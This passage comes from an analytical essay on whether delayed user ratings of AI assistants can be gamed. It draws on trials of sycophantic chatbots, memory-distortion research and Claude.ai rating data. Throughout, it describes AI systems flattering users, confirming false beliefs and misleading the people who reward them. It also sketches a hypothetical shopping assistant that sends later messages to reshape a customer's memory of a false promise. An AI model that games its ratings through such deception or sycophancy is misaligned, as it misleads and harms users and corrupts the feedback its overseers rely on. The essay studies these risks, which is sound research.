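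In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues varied how much an AI agreed with users instead of how warm it was. They recruited 1,400 American adults and analysed data from 1,364. Participants in three groups had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o about personal problems, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. A fourth group, the control, used no AI. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering or had already done something unwise, so that uncritical support could do harm.

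After every session, participants rated how helpful the conversation was, how well the AI understood them and how they felt. The sycophantic version scored higher than the neutral and challenging ones on all three. Over the three weeks, participants felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and neutral versions, although neither had access to earlier conversations. The increase was faster with the sycophantic version. The other session ratings stayed flat or declined slightly.

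It isn't clear why warmth lost much of its appeal and agreement didn't. People may tire of an AI that talks about itself sooner than they tire of one that agrees with them. The trials also differed in length, topics and underlying model, so comparing them can't settle the question. Agreement is the more worrying trait for delayed ratings, because repeated experience did little to lower people's ratings of it.

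In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One version of the model received no information about the participant, one received summaries of the earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a survey. Participants rated the AI every day, and their perceptions of its competence, usefulness and closeness changed more with repeated exposure than with personalisation. Most relationship advice can't show results within five days, so familiarity probably accounts for much of that change.

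People drop out of these trials, just as they stop giving everyday ratings. About 89% of participants finished the month in Kirk and colleagues' trial, and 84% of those with an AI completed all 12 sessions in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial. Akbulut and colleagues excluded anyone who missed a day. These completion rates are good for such studies, but the researchers paid people to come back. Without payment, more of the dissatisfied users would probably miss the later ratings.

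### Ratings and measured benefit

If the argument for waiting is right, ratings should fall when the AI's help has done no good. The longer trials measured benefit separately from ratings, so their results can partly test this.

Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month. Participants with relationship-seeking versions ended up no better or worse on these measures than those with relationship-avoiding ones. They were in a slightly better mood after each conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. Helpfulness scores did not favour the relationship-seeking versions either, but engagement scores favoured them throughout. This suggests that asking people whether an AI is helpful is harder to game with charm than asking whether they enjoy it.

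Something similar happened with conversation topics. People who discussed emotional problems at first found the AI more engaging than people who discussed politics did. Their helpfulness scores then fell by 0.28 points per session relative to the political group's, and they ended the month with worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. The scores and the benefit moved in the same direction, but the difference in health was small and participants may not have noticed it.

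In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people who talked to the sycophantic AI rated it as more helpful throughout, but they didn't feel better understood by other people or become more willing to question their own views. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for people who talked to the neutral version. This difference is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. They also didn't follow up how participants' decisions turned out, so the trial doesn't show that the sycophantic advice failed. But it shows how an AI could do harm that doesn't lower its later ratings. To mark the AI down, a participant would have to notice that she had become a little less satisfied with her social life and then connect this with the chatbot.

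*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial closest to a delayed rating in everyday life. Each of its 2,302 British participants had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a ninth talked about hobbies. The eight groups differed in how the researchers had instructed the AI and whether it had personal information. Immediately afterwards, participants rated the advice for value, safety and other qualities, and said whether they intended to follow it. Two to three weeks later, without further conversations in the study, about 95% came back and answered a question about the same advice: "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?"

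Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 76% said they had followed the advice, and they rated its effect about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't followed it. People who followed advice about hobbies also rated it about one point higher than those who didn't, and on average the two kinds of advice received equally good scores. Well-being was slightly worse immediately after advice on personal problems than after a chat about hobbies, and the difference was gone by the follow-up. A company that saw only the answers about personal problems would conclude that its advice was working.

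A user who rates advice after three weeks can't tell whether she would have felt as good without it. If her sleep improved during a quiet month at work, for example, the lighter workload may have been the cause. Waiting longer to rate the advice doesn't solve this.

The extra point for following advice suggests another way to game a delayed rating. If acting on advice makes people think better of it, an assistant can raise its later scores by recommending things people will readily do, whether or not they help. Acting on the advice may not be what raises the ratings, since people who follow advice may simply be more motivated to change their lives, as Luettgau and colleagues point out. But giving the AI personal information did raise the share of people who reported acting on its advice, from 74% to 78%. In an exploratory analysis, people also followed advice more often after conversations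 with more flattery, though the researchers didn't vary flattery, so it may not be the cause.

The trial can't show whether ratings rose or fell over time, because people answered different questions immediately and later. It also didn't test whether people would have marked down bad advice three weeks later, because they received hardly any. The researchers screened every reply and replaced the dangerous ones, and when they checked the flagged replies by hand, only 0.09% of all the AI's messages were potentially harmful.

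### How much of a rating concerns the outcome

A rating can also reflect what people expected before they started. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, separated expectations from performance by misleading some people about which model they were using. Each of the 162 participants used one of six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4. Before starting, they saw a page that described either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same company. Participants then used the model to recreate an image, write to an employer and invent funny acronyms. They rated its usefulness, ease of use and intelligence before and after these tasks, and another language model scored the quality of their work.

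The page's description clearly affected people's ratings before they used the model. People who believed they had a stronger model than they did rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who believed they had a weaker one. After the three tasks, the first group had lowered its ratings and the second had raised its own, but a gap remained. The quality of the work depended on the model people actually used, and the description had no significant effect on it.

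Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings. The quality of the person's work predicted almost none of it. Much better predictors were whether the model had met the person's expectations and how much their confidence in working with it had grown. Ratings changed by about half a standard deviation for each standard deviation in how well the model met expectations, and by 0.36 or 0.47 standard deviations, depending on the questionnaire, for each standard deviation of growth in confidence.

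This probably understates how much performance matters. Quality scores for acronyms and letters are noisy, and noise weakens any measured link between quality and ratings. The language model's scores had a correlation of only 0.30 with human judges' scores, about the same as the judges had with each other, but they were good enough to show that stronger models produced better work. The link between expectations and ratings is also partly built in, because someone who reports that a model fell short of her expectations and then lowers her rating is giving nearly the same answer twice. That objection doesn't apply to confidence, which concerns the user's own abilities.

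When participants rated the model a second time, after using it, they also had little evidence of how well they had done. They could see whether their image resembled the target, but nobody had told them whether an employer would have liked their letter. The inflated description lost only part of its effect, whereas in the shop study, where buyers learned one plain fact, the rating of the assistant with inflated claims fell by more than a point. Delayed ratings would probably correct a false claim about a television much better than a false claim about how to handle a difficult colleague.

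In the shop, the assistant writes its own pitch during the chat, so it can set the expectations by which the customer later judges it. Participants given an inflated description still gave higher ratings at the end, which suggests that when outcomes are unclear, even a delayed rating would favour overselling. Scoring the change between the two ratings would reward underselling instead, and the largest rises here came from people who had expected too little.

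Morabito and colleagues recommend that anyone relying on user judgements either hide which model people are using or measure their expectations too. For delayed ratings, a company could ask the shopper at the end of the chat how sure she is that the TV has 8K, and keep her answer with her rating. If she was certain then and disappointed a month later, that is much better evidence of a false claim than a low rating alone.

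### What none of the trials varied

None of these trials randomly varied when people rated the same help, or whether the AI stayed in touch with them between giving advice and a later rating of it. The table shows how each trial handled the three things that can happen during a delay.

| Study | What people rated | Time covered | Outcome evidence | Contact with the AI between ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
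| Liang and colleagues | The same service, twice | About five minutes | Buyers learned whether the item met the requirement | None |
| Kirk and colleagues | Each day's conversation | Four weeks | Whatever happened in people's lives | Every weekday |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Each session's conversation | Three weeks | Whatever happened in people's lives | Four times a week |
| Akbulut and colleagues | The AI, every day | Five days | Very little | Every day |
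| Luettgau and colleagues | The same advice, with different questions | Two to three weeks | Whatever came of the advice | None in the study |
| Morabito and colleagues | The same model, before and after use | One session | Their own work, without its score | The three tasks |

Kirk and colleagues came closest to varying how much contact people had with the AI. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation with it at the start of a month and completed a survey at the end. People who had talked to it every weekday were about twice as likely to say goodbye to it as those who had talked to it once. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one trial or the other, and the comparison concerns attachment, not how people later judged their first conversation.

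Kirk and colleagues randomly varied whether the AI could draw on earlier conversations, which it would need to do to defend its past advice. Memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the AI. That is mildly reassuring, but the AI had no incentive to use its memory to defend its past advice. None of these trials trained an AI on the ratings it collected.

An experiment with people could use the shop to fill the gap. Participants would buy something inexpensive with money from the researchers, on the advice of either an honest or a misleading assistant. Only half of each group would be allowed to keep talking to the assistant over the next month. Everyone would keep the product and rate the original advice once, on day 30. The experiment would test whether later contact narrows the difference in ratings between honest and misleading advice.

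The sample size would be manageable. Suppose that misleading advice lowers the assistant's rating by 1.06 points without contact, as in the study by Liang and colleagues, and that contact halves this penalty. If ratings vary as much as they did in that study, about 800 people split evenly among the four groups would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is fewer than Akbulut and colleagues recruited. If contact removed only a quarter of the penalty, the experiment would need about 3,200 people.

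Such an experiment would have to deceive people, as Morabito and colleagues did before explaining the deception at the end. Researchers could limit the harm by using cheap products and giving full refunds. They could also ask participants on day 30 what the assistant had promised, before showing them the original chat. The answers would help show whether participants who rate a misleading assistant highly have forgotten the false claim or remember it and no longer mind.

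## What memory experiments show about delay

Nobody has run the month-long shop experiment, but psychologists have spent fifty years studying what happens to a memory between an event and a question about it. In their standard experiment, people watch something, such as slides of a car accident. Some then read an account of it that contains a false detail. Finally, everyone answers questions about what they originally saw, and the people who read the false detail are more likely to report it. Psychologists call this the *misinformation effect*. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a preprint that pools 480 studies with about 59,000 participants, puts the average effect at nearly three quarters of a standard deviation, which is fairly large, though it varied a lot between studies.

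The argument against waiting also depends on memories getting easier to change over time, which would give an assistant more power over a rating on day 30 than over one on day 5.

In the shop, the event is the original chat, including the assistant's false claim about 8K, and the shopper may remember it well. The equivalent of the misleading account would come later, for instance if the assistant wrote on day 12, "As I said, this set gets very close to 8K." If she accepted that, she would remember a fair description instead of a false promise and have less reason to give a low rating.

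### Early and late suggestions

A message like this splits the wait into two intervals, one from the chat to the message and one from the message to the rating. When the rating comes 30 days after the chat, a message sent on day 2 reaches the user while the memory is fresh, but its effect then has four weeks to fade. A message sent on day 28 reaches the user when the memory is four weeks old, but its effect has to last only two days.

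In the classic comparison, *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (1978), Loftus, Miller and Burns showed 648 students slides in which a red car stops at a junction, turns and knocks down a pedestrian. Half the students saw a stop sign at the junction and half saw a yield sign. A questionnaire then mentioned the correct sign, the wrong sign or no sign. Some students filled it in immediately after the slides and others just before the memory test, which most of them took between 20 minutes and a week after the slides. They had to pick the slide they had seen from a pair, so guessing would be right half the time.

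Among students who had read about the wrong sign, 46% picked the correct slide if they had read about it early, and 31.5% if they had read about it just before the test. The early suggestion reduced accuracy mostly at once, and a week later the students who had read it were close to guessing. The late suggestion reduced accuracy more the longer students had waited before reading it. It also left them more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

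Loftus (2005), in *Planting misinformation in the human mind*, explains why late suggestions work better with a principle called *discrepancy detection*. A memory is more likely to change if the person doesn't immediately notice that the new information contradicts it. Someone who clearly remembers a stop sign will notice when a question mentions a yield sign. Once the memory has faded, she has nothing to compare the question with. In the 1978 experiment, students who had read nothing about a sign were up to 87% correct when tested immediately but were guessing by the second day.

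But Loftus notes that people sometimes notice the contradiction and accept the false suggestion anyway, because they conclude that they must have been mistaken. O'Donnell and Chan (2025), in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, repeated a 1979 experiment by Loftus in which people had resisted a blatantly false suggestion. The new participants didn't resist it, as Loftus (2025) acknowledges in *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*. So a good memory of the promise may protect the shopper less than the principle implies.

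The 1978 design also can't separate the effect of the delay before the suggestion from the effect of the delay after it. Early suggestions always came long before the test and late ones shortly before it, so the late suggestion could have worked better because the memory was weaker, because the suggestion was fresher, or both. Loftus, Miller and Burns acknowledge that varying the two delays separately would have been better. That would have required nearly three times as many students, and colleagues were already complaining about how quickly the researchers were using up the department's volunteers.

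For a company choosing when to send its rating form, it hardly matters whether a misleading message works because memory has faded or because the message is recent, since a message sent just before a delayed form benefits from both. The distinction matters more for the claim that time alone makes memory easier to change. In an experiment by Dooling and Christiaansen (1977), misleading information distorted memory more when it came before the wait than after it, the opposite of the traffic-sign result. Their false information was the name of a famous person, about whom people already knew a great deal, whereas a traffic sign is a minor detail. Neither team could explain why this difference would reverse the result.

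The preprint that pools 480 studies also found a larger misinformation effect in studies where people who hadn't been misled remembered the event well. This is partly because researchers measure the effect as lost accuracy, and people who have already forgotten the event have little accuracy to lose.

Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, replicated the 1978 experiment online, using a car accident filmed in the video game Grand Theft Auto. People who read a misleading witness statement in a second session reported the correct sign less often. When the test offered four options and let people bet points on their answers, the effect was smaller but still there. The researchers conclude that some people go along with the suggestion to please the experimenter, but that this doesn't explain the whole effect.

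### Suggestions fade too

Several experiments found that false suggestions had less effect as time passed after the event, because people forgot the suggestion as well. If a weak memory of the event were all that mattered, the suggestions would have had more effect.

In *The detrimental effects of delay on the endorsement of misleading details*, Shah and Knott (2023) showed people pictures of an assault, a cemetery and a restaurant. Ten minutes later, participants answered questions that included false details, some minor, such as the wrong colour for a woman's top, and some major, such as a large pigeon that wasn't there. They took a memory test after another ten minutes and a second one, about different details, a week later. The final sample was 46 people.

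The experiment closest to the shop is Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues' *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), because a chatbot made the suggestions. People watched a silent video of an armed robbery, and then a chatbot built on a language model asked them about it. Five of its questions contained something false, and it had instructions to agree with whatever they answered. A control group went straight from the video to the memory test. Everyone took the test again a week later.

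The table gives the share of false details that people reported, first for those who had been misled and then for those who had not.

| False details | Soon afterwards | A week later | Change in the gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, all three pictures (Shah and Knott) | 53% against 13% | 33% against 28% | 40 to 5 |
| Minor, cemetery (Shah and Knott) | 61% against 21% | 32% against 28% | 40 to 4 |
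| Minor, restaurant (Shah and Knott) | 54% against 25% | 36% against 40% | 29 to −4 |
| Minor, assault (Shah and Knott) | 56% against 34% | 48% against 34% | 22 to 14 |
| Chatbot interview (Chan and colleagues) | 36.4% against 10.8% | 36.8% against 20.4% | 26 to 16 |

The gap between misled people and controls shrank in every row. In most of Shah and Knott's results, misled people reported fewer false details after a week, while controls guessed wrong more often. In the chatbot experiment, the misled group's results stayed the same and the control group's got worse. Some of the control group's errors may come from the first test, since everyone answered the same questions twice.

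If the worry is that users will remember something false, the chatbot result is bad news, because the false memories left by a single interview had not faded at all a week later. Training, however, responds to the difference between the ratings of a misleading assistant and an honest one. The closest equivalent here is the gap, which shrank by more than a third.

Shah and Knott suggest that a false detail has an advantage at first because it is the most recent thing the person has heard. After a week, they think, memories of both the picture and the false detail have faded, so the advantage is gone. They found a lasting effect only for minor details of the most upsetting picture, which showed an assault, perhaps because arousal helps the brain store a suggestion along with the event. But the difference between pictures narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), and the study used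 only one picture of each kind, so it is hard to know what caused the difference. Only 22 people took the immediate test on major details, and 24 took the later one.

They also cite earlier experiments in which the misinformation effect grew with time. One possible reason is that people forget where a detail came from sooner than they forget the detail. Loftus describes an experiment by Higham (1998), who asked people whether each detail had appeared in the event, in the misleading account or in both. People tested soon after the account were less likely to place a false detail in the event alone, presumably because they remembered reading it. On day 13, the shopper knows that "very close to 8K" came from yesterday's message, but by day 30 she may think it was in the original chat.

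The chatbot result comes from one experiment with 200 people, and no replication seems to have appeared. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes the result as a sign that AI interviews could become a new way of influencing memory, but doesn't cite a replication. Loftus is an author of both the review and the chatbot study.

### Seven months later

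Laboratory experiments rarely last longer than a week or so, which is short for a rating window. *Susceptibility to long-term misinformation effect outside of the laboratory* (Lommen, Engelhard and van den Hout, 2013) reports a much longer study of Dutch soldiers. About two months after the soldiers came home from Afghanistan, an interviewer described a harmless but fictitious missile attack on their base on New Year's Eve, with details such as the sound of the explosion, and asked whether they had experienced it. Seven months later, 55 of the 213 soldiers who had said no (26%) reported on a questionnaire that they had experienced it.

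A shopper who receives the "very close to 8K" message might reject it at the time and still believe it months later. But the study by Lommen and colleagues had no control group of soldiers who heard nothing about the attack. Reports of other stressful events also rose between the two questionnaires, by 10% on average, so some of the 26% may have reported the attack even if the interviewer had not mentioned it. The study also used only one question to measure the effect, and some soldiers may have misunderstood it.

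Soldiers who had been through more stressful events were more likely to report the attack, at least if they were also in a state of high arousal. The researchers think similar experiences made the false attack easier to imagine. Buying a television is much less stressful, but a user who has had dozens of conversations with the same assistant could also form false memories, because an invented remark would fit in with her many real memories.

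### What this does to the worked model

An early suggestion does not necessarily grow stronger while the user waits. It may hold steady or fade, and its advantage over no suggestion usually shrinks. A late suggestion works better after a wait because the original memory has weakened by then. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues agree about late suggestions and add that repetition strengthens them. In an experiment they describe, people who were exposed to a false detail three times were more likely to accept it than people exposed to it once.

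The worked model assumed that every later contact adds 0.05 to the rating of inflated advice and that this gain is permanent. We can replace that with a gain that fades. The gap in the chatbot experiment shrank at a rate that would halve it about every 11 days, and the gap for Shah and Knott's major details would halve in a little over two days. Suppose the gain from each contact halves every seven days, and the assistant contacts the user every three days as before:

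- By day 30, ten contacts have added about 0.18 to the rating instead of 0.50. Honest advice is still ahead, by 0.08.
- Inflated advice overtakes honest advice around day 35 instead of day 23.
- The contacts on days 24, 27 and 30 supply more than 60% of the 0.18.
- If the assistant stays silent for the last week, the total falls to about 0.07.

If suggestions fade like this, a company could remove most of the assistant's influence by stopping it from contacting users for about a week before the form arrives, rather than for the whole month. This calculation leaves out the added effect of repetition and assumes that a gain in ratings fades like a false memory of a picture, an assumption nobody has tested.

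### Asking early can help or hurt

A company that wants delayed ratings will often collect immediate ones too. Asking for the immediate rating may affect what the user remembers when she gives the delayed one.

Thomas, Gordon and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility*, showed people a 42-minute episode of the television thriller *24*. One group then took a memory test on the episode while another played Tetris. Both groups then read a summary in which a third of the key details were false. When the final test followed immediately, those who had taken the first test answered with the false details 34% of the time, compared with 23% for the Tetris players. The first test seems to have drawn people's attention to the details that the summary got wrong.

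A second experiment put 48 hours between the summary and the final test. The extra errors disappeared, and the people who had taken the early test remembered the episode better. They answered 60% of questions correctly, compared with 46% for the others. Their attention to the false details had worn off, but practice at recalling the real ones still helped.

Jason Chan and Langley (2011) found a less reassuring result. They waited a week before the final test, and people who had taken an early test were still more likely to report false details. Thomas and colleagues, whose participants read the misleading account at their own pace, think the results may differ because Chan and Langley played it as a recording.

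If the shop asked the customer at the end of the chat what the assistant had promised, that would be an early test of this kind. She would probably remember the promise better, but might also pay more attention to later messages that misdescribe it. A star rating doesn't make her recall anything specific, so it should have less of both effects. The shop can avoid the risk by storing her answer and showing it to her on day 30.

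### Remembering one's own choice kindly

Memory can also favour an assistant even if it says nothing after the chat. *Choice-supportive misremembering* is the tendency to remember an option as better than it was because one chose it. For example, someone who chose between two houses may remember the rejected house's good view as belonging to the one she bought.

Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017), in *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, reviewed experiments in which people chose between options with several features and later took a memory test. There was solid evidence that people misremembered which option had which feature, at least when they only had to recognise the features. The evidence was much weaker for other mistakes, such as inventing features or forgetting the bad ones.

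Little is known about the effect of delay. Lind and colleagues found no study that had tested it systematically, and the longest delay reported in any experiment was two days. The one clear comparison, between 30 minutes and two days, showed no significant difference in how much people's memories favoured the option they chose. After two days, though, their memories tended to favour the option they believed they had chosen, even if they had actually chosen the other one.

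Another of the reviewed experiments, by Benney and Henkel, is more relevant to advice. People's memories didn't favour an option the experimenters had assigned to them unless they were told that the assignment was in their best interest, in which case their memories favoured it about as much as if they had chosen it themselves. A shopping assistant makes much the same claim when it recommends a product, so a customer may remember a television favourably even if the assistant did most of the choosing.

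This bias helps both honest and dishonest assistants if each sells the customer something. It could favor the dishonest one if the honest one sells her nothing, because she then has no purchase to remember kindly. But she also chose to leave the shop, and she may remember that choice kindly too. Memory can also lead people to overstate their own progress, such as how much a course has improved them.

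### Verdicts that people store and verdicts that they rebuild

These experiments all test memory for details, which leaves open how much an overall judgement, such as a rating, depends on that memory. The standard answer to that question comes from Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park (1986), who distinguished *on-line* judgements, which people form while the information is arriving, from *memory-based* judgements, which they put together from memory when asked.

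If the shopper decides during the chat that the assistant is excellent, she can remember that opinion on day 30 even if she has forgotten every sentence, just as people can know they disliked a film whose plot they can't recount. But if she only wanted a television and never formed an opinion of the service, she has to form one from whatever she still remembers when she fills in the form. Only this second kind of rating depends fully on what she remembers of the service, so a false memory of the promise can change it most easily.

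Later tests have found that the two kinds of judgement are not completely separate. In one, people rated the pleasantness of lists of words. A distracting task before the rating made people more likely to forget an unpleasant word at the end of the list, and that word then affected their ratings less, even though they had been free to form an opinion as they read. So even a judgement formed along the way seems to depend partly on what the person remembers when asked.

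Later messages affect a stored verdict less than a rebuilt one, but a stored verdict is essentially the immediate rating, so it is still influenced by the charm and false confidence of the original chat. The worked model's assumption that a good impression outlasts the memory of the advice is plausible if the shopper stored a verdict, but less so if she rebuilds one from memories that are all fading.

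Collecting an immediate rating may make people more likely to repeat their first opinion when they rate again later. A user who clicked four stars on day 0 has formed an opinion that she can repeat on day 30. Clear evidence can still change such an opinion, as it did for the misled buyers in the shop study by Liang and colleagues. The risk of repeating an old opinion is greater when the outcome is hard to see.

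### From traffic signs to advice

The shopper should be harder to mislead than a witness, partly because her requirement for 8K was the whole point of the conversation, whereas the students had no reason to notice which sign stood at the junction. But Shah and Knott found no evidence that details at the centre of a picture resisted suggestion over time better than those at the edges, so we shouldn't assume that an important detail is safe from suggestion.

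Reading the box also gives her reason to be suspicious. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Blank and Launay (2014) in which warning people, after the fact, that an account they had read might be misleading cut the misinformation effect nearly in half, though results ranged from no benefit to complete protection. A box labeled 4K might work as such a warning, and would also give her a reason to go back over what the assistant had told her. In an experiment by Eakin and colleagues, however, an immediate warning failed when people had encountered the false detail several times. An assistant that talks to her every few days can repeat its version of the promise many times before she gets suspicious.

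In the laboratory tests, people also choose between two or more possible answers to a factual question, while on a rating form they judge how good the help was. Someone may misremember a detail without changing her opinion of the help, or change her opinion for another reason, such as deciding that resolution doesn't matter. No experiment described here measured how much a false memory of a promise changes a rating of the person or system that made it. The effect is probably strong in the television example, where one fact decides whether the advice was good. For career or friendship advice, no single sentence matters that much, and users are probably more likely to rely on a general impression.

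Unlike witnesses, the shopper also has a chat log. Psychologists still disagree about whether a false suggestion overwrites the original memory or only blocks access to it. Wiechert and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by showing the misleading version first, and they interpret their result cautiously. A company doesn't need to settle the question, because the log preserves what the assistant said, whatever has happened to the shopper's memory.

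## Ratings collected from AI systems in everyday use

Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser extension, BITE, whose rating form shows users their old chat so they don't have to remember it. They tested it on people's ordinary use of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Eight regular chatbot users aged 18 to 34, most of them students, installed it for two weeks. BITE recorded 182 of their conversations, and participants rated 71 of these twice, on average 44 hours apart.

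### Two days later

Both times, participants scored the chatbot's response from 1 to 5 on several questions. The scores changed as follows:

| Question | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

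All five averages became less favorable to the chatbot, including harmfulness, where a higher score is worse. Only the change in trust had a p-value below the usual threshold of .05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large by chance if nothing had really changed. The questionnaire also asked whether the response was helpful, the question closest to a thumbs-up, but the published results don't give the change for it.

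The trust result is weaker than it looks. If nothing had really changed, five independent tests would still have a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below .05. The usual correction for five tests would require a p-value below .01.

Clarity scores fell 29 times and never rose. This would have been highly significant if the researchers had treated each conversation as separate evidence, but the p-value of .068 suggests that they compared participants instead. That would be the right choice, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. The standard approximation also gives .068 when four people's scores all change in the same direction, so all 29 drops may have come from four people.

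The survey itself may have lowered the scores. The second prompt asked participants whether they would now rate the conversation differently, which invites a change, and a clarity rating that started at 5 could only stay the same or fall. One participant said that answering the surveys repeatedly had made her more aware of how readily chatbots affirm what people tell them.

### Why people changed their scores

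In interviews, some participants said they had changed their minds after using the advice, for example after running code the chatbot had written. One described a recipe that seemed fine until she cooked it. She needed YouTube to understand the steps and ended up with less food than she expected. She hadn't rated that conversation through BITE. Another used a travel itinerary to choose sights and hotels but found it less dependable for hotel prices.

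Other users had checked ChatGPT's answers. An estate agent asked it about a workplace policy and emailed the answer to her colleagues with complete confidence. One of them told her that the policy had been repealed, and she confirmed this elsewhere. This is the study's best example of what a delayed rating can add, because the correction came from a person and a source that the chatbot couldn't influence.

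Checking an answer can also raise its rating. One participant discussed a school project with a chatbot, read several papers on the subject, and then gave the answer higher scores for relevance and accuracy. Immediate ratings can therefore be too low as well as too high, and checking may raise ratings most for honest answers that sound unimpressive.

Participants also had to recall what they had asked, which parts of the answer they had used, and what had happened since. BITE showed them the old exchange and a summary of related activity, and participants said their browsing records reminded them of what they had looked up and which alternatives they had considered. Because participants had these reminders and only two days in which to forget, the study can't show how much ordinary forgetting distorts a later rating.

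### What the falling scores leave open

The falling scores support the case for waiting only if bad advice lost more trust than good advice. If every answer lost 0.38 points within two days, the drop would provide no useful signal for training. The study can't distinguish these cases because it didn't measure how well the advice worked. Hindsight bias could also have lowered the scores of reasonable answers.

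The mix of topics also limits the evidence, since homework and assignments made up 69% of the recorded conversations, compared with 9.6% for shopping and 5.8% for travel. A student can often check an answer within two days but will rarely have a grade by then. The study is therefore better evidence about people checking answers than about people living with the consequences of advice.

Nobody trained a chatbot on these ratings, so they show how people reconsider help from an assistant that could not have learned what raises the second score. An assistant trained on that score might prevent the drop by giving better answers, or it might learn to reassure users when they return.

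In daily check-ins, participants kept reporting that they agreed with chatbots' responses and acted on them, even though their trust in particular answers often fell when they rated those answers a second time. If that is typical, a company that tracked only whether people kept using its assistant would miss most of what it could learn from second ratings.

### Thumbs-up on Claude.ai

Companies have far larger collections of immediate ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations on Claude.ai, the chatbot service of the AI company Anthropic, where two of them worked. They looked for conversations with *disempowerment potential*, meaning those that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. For example, Claude might confirm that a user's relatives are conspiring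 against him, declare who is in the right in a marriage, or write romantic messages that the user sends word for word.

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, graded each conversation from "none" to "severe" on each kind of potential. In a check of 350 gradings, its grade matched a human's exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The analysis then covered more than 500,000 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Of these ratings, 79.8% were positive. The positive share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds.

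The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so it doesn't arise just because people rate chats about relationships more generously than chats about code. But the comparison is between different conversations. The researchers don't know how the same users would have rated a franker answer, so they can't say that Claude's answers gamed the ratings. People who click the rating buttons are also self-selected. The finding is best read as evidence that users don't generally mark this kind of answer down at the time.

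In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025, only 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of some kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. A small share of bad cases can still matter in training. In a simulation by Williams and colleagues, a therapy assistant learned to mislead the 2% of users who rewarded it.

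Between October 2024 and October 2025, the share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% to 83.7%, and the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also rose. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Better models may have reduced complaints about simple failures, and the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. A company that tracked only its thumbs data would have seen steady improvement and missed the rise in disempowerment potential.

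The researchers also tested whether a preference model, or reward model, showed the same preference for disempowering answers as the thumbs ratings. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the model to pick the best from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering answers among those picked changed little as the sets grew. The model therefore lacked the strong preference for disempowering answers that the raw thumbs data would suggest, but it also did little to reduce their share.

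### When the harm had already happened

A thumbs-up is normally an immediate rating. But some of the conversations ran to a hundred exchanges or more, and users came back to them to report what had happened after they took Claude's advice. A rating given at that point comes after the user has seen some evidence of the outcome and has had a lot more contact with Claude. Training experiments have not tested this combination. These cases are therefore the closest examples in everyday data of the disputed kind of delayed rating, though it isn't always clear whether the user is rating the original advice or the latest reply.

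Sharma and colleagues searched the transcripts for signs that harm had occurred. One group of users had sent messages Claude drafted, often to a partner or a relative, and regretted it. They reported rejections, worse arguments and people blocking them, and some said the words hadn't felt like their own. Conversations with this kind of harm had a much lower thumbs-up rate than the baseline.

Another group of users came to believe something false, such as an elaborate conspiracy, after Claude confirmed it. Some ended relationships or prepared public announcements as a result, and the consequences included lost money and legal trouble. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret. This group's conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

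Seeing a bad outcome corrects a user's delayed rating only if the user recognises the outcome as bad and blames the advice. Someone whose partner blocks her after a message knows that it went badly, and if she connects this with Claude, her rating falls. Someone who believes in a conspiracy can take the loss of a friend as proof that the friend was part of it.

But much of the contrast comes from how Sharma and colleagues identified these cases. They told the grading model to count an action as harmful only if the user took it because of Claude and also either expressed regret or said that it hadn't reflected her own judgement. Users who regret following advice will tend to rate it badly. A user who sent a disastrous message and blamed the recipient for the result would not count.

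The circularity also works in the other direction. The grading model could count a false belief as harm just because the user expressed conviction, for example by thanking Claude for opening her eyes, and a user who writes that is likely to click thumbs-up. The high ratings in this group and the low ratings in the other therefore don't measure how often a bad outcome changes a user's mind.

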